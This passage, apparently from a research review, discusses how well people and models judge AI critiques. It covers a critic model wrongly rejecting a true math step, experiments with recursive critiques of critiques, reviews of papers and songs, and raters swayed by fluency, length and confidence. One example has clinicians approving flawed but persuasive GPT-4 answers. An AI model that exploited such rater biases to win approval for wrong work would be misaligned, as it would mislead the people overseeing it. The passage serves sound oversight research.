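One published example shows what a location test can miss. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square. In the solution, x is the first number and y² is the sum, so 4x + 12 = y². The next step is the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B approved this step. The trained critic rejected it on the grounds that y only has to be even. Yang and colleagues present this as the better critique.

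But the statement is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd. This makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6, and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8. The critic had forgotten that x must be even. It would be fair to criticise the solution for not proving its claim, but the critic called the claim itself incorrect. An outcome reward would give this critique full marks if the step was labelled wrong.

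### Critiques of critiques

If checking an answer is easier than writing one, checking a critique may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. They were not experts in the subjects tested and had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage. The researchers marked their final answers against the answer keys of Chinese exams.

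At the first stage, people answered a question. At the second, someone read two of these answers, explained what was right or wrong with them and gave their own answer. At the third, another person did the same after reading two answers and two critiques.

Each extra stage takes more work, so Wen and colleagues also ran majority votes that required about as much effort. The middle column below shows the better result from two such votes, one among answers and one among critiques.

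| Test | One person's answer | Best vote with similar effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose a lot from the first column to the last, but most of the gain came from combining several people's work. Each test had only 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 percentage points. Outside mathematics, critiques of critiques beat the best vote by no more than one question.

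The same annotators then reviewed answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. Without help, they answered 44 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly. With two critiques by the 72-billion-parameter model, they answered 70 per cent correctly, while the critiques themselves were 62 per cent accurate. This is better evidence that people can supervise a model that outperforms them. But adding another layer of critique lowered their accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

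The models did worse as critics of critiques. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, it reached the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time after reading one correct and one incorrect response, but only 1.1 per cent of the time when both responses were wrong. Another layer of critique barely changed either figure. These are fairly small models from 2024, and current ones may do better, but the result shows that further critique adds little when the critic accepts the answers it is given.

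### Reviews of papers and songs

Scientific papers seldom come with a complete list of their flaws, so researchers who study peer review have to compare reviews directly. For *PeerCheck* (2026), people evaluated 160 reviews of 40 papers. Humans wrote some of the reviews, and models wrote the rest with three kinds of prompting. The human reviews were rated best overall and most faithful to the papers. The models' reviews from a revised prompt were rated the most specific, and more constructive than those from the standard prompt.

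*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that human reviewers paid more attention to how a paper framed its scientific question and to which revisions mattered most, while models put more weight on explanation and explicit argument. Telling a model to act as an expert made its criticism more systematic, but not more human in every respect.

Critiques of music are even harder to check against a correct answer. *MuseCritic* (2026) trained a model to criticise songs using critiques written by Gemini 3 Pro. Eight people with musical expertise checked these critiques first, with two of them listening to each song and having to agree that the critique matched what they heard. Three reviewers later assessed 100 of the trained model's critiques and unanimously accepted 82. This suggests that the model's critiques were usually sound, but the reviewers did not assess human critiques to the same standard,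 so we can't tell whether a music critic would have done better.

### Length, fluency and confidence

All these comparisons depend on someone recognising a good critique, but a rater may reward good writing instead. In the Prometheus study, crowdworkers rejected feedback as too abstract even though it gave the correct direction of a shadow. *RealCritic*'s evaluators gave high ratings to critiques with wrong verdicts, possibly for a similar reason, though such critiques can still contain useful analysis.

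The clearest sign of a model judge preferring fluency comes from *LitReview Arena* (2026), in which experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models. A Qwen model that judged the same drafts gave the human ones an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's a score of 2,490. The Elo formula predicts that, with this gap, a human draft would win fewer than one comparison in 200,000. The researchers suggest that the judge scored model-like fluency as if it were quality. It agreed moderately well with the experts on which drafts covered the expected papers, but was less reliable at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes. A judge of critiques has to make the same distinction, although the drafts in this study were literature reviews.

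The effect of critique length on scores may be easier to control. Lan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 scored longer critiques higher when it could compare them with a concise, human-checked reference. This result may not hold for human raters or for GPT-4 without a reference.

Experts can also be too trusting. The clinicians whom Recchia and colleagues compared with models approved 92 per cent of the correct medical answers but also 56 per cent of the flawed ones. GPT-4's detailed arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have already believed the same wrong answers. Another result gives the first explanation some support. Partway through the project, the researchers told the clinicians who were marking errors that the model got only 20 per cent of these questions right. One clinician, who worked on all the questions, then agreed with the model less often (58 per cent of the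 time, down from 69) and with the answer key more often (58 per cent, up from 46). The other clinicians did not change, and the later questions were different, so the warning may not have been the cause.

Raters' confidence is not a reliable check either. In Wen and colleagues' English test, people who reviewed the larger model's work were most accurate, at 72 per cent, when they read the most layers of critique. Yet they were slightly less confident on average at that stage than at the two earlier stages of review, where they were right 64 to 67 per cent of the time.

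Known flaws would allow a more direct test of raters. Researchers could write a true and a false critique of the mountain program, then vary the length and confidence of each without changing its claims. If raters preferred a long, confident critique that missed the skipped height to a short one that found it, their preference would have to come from the style.
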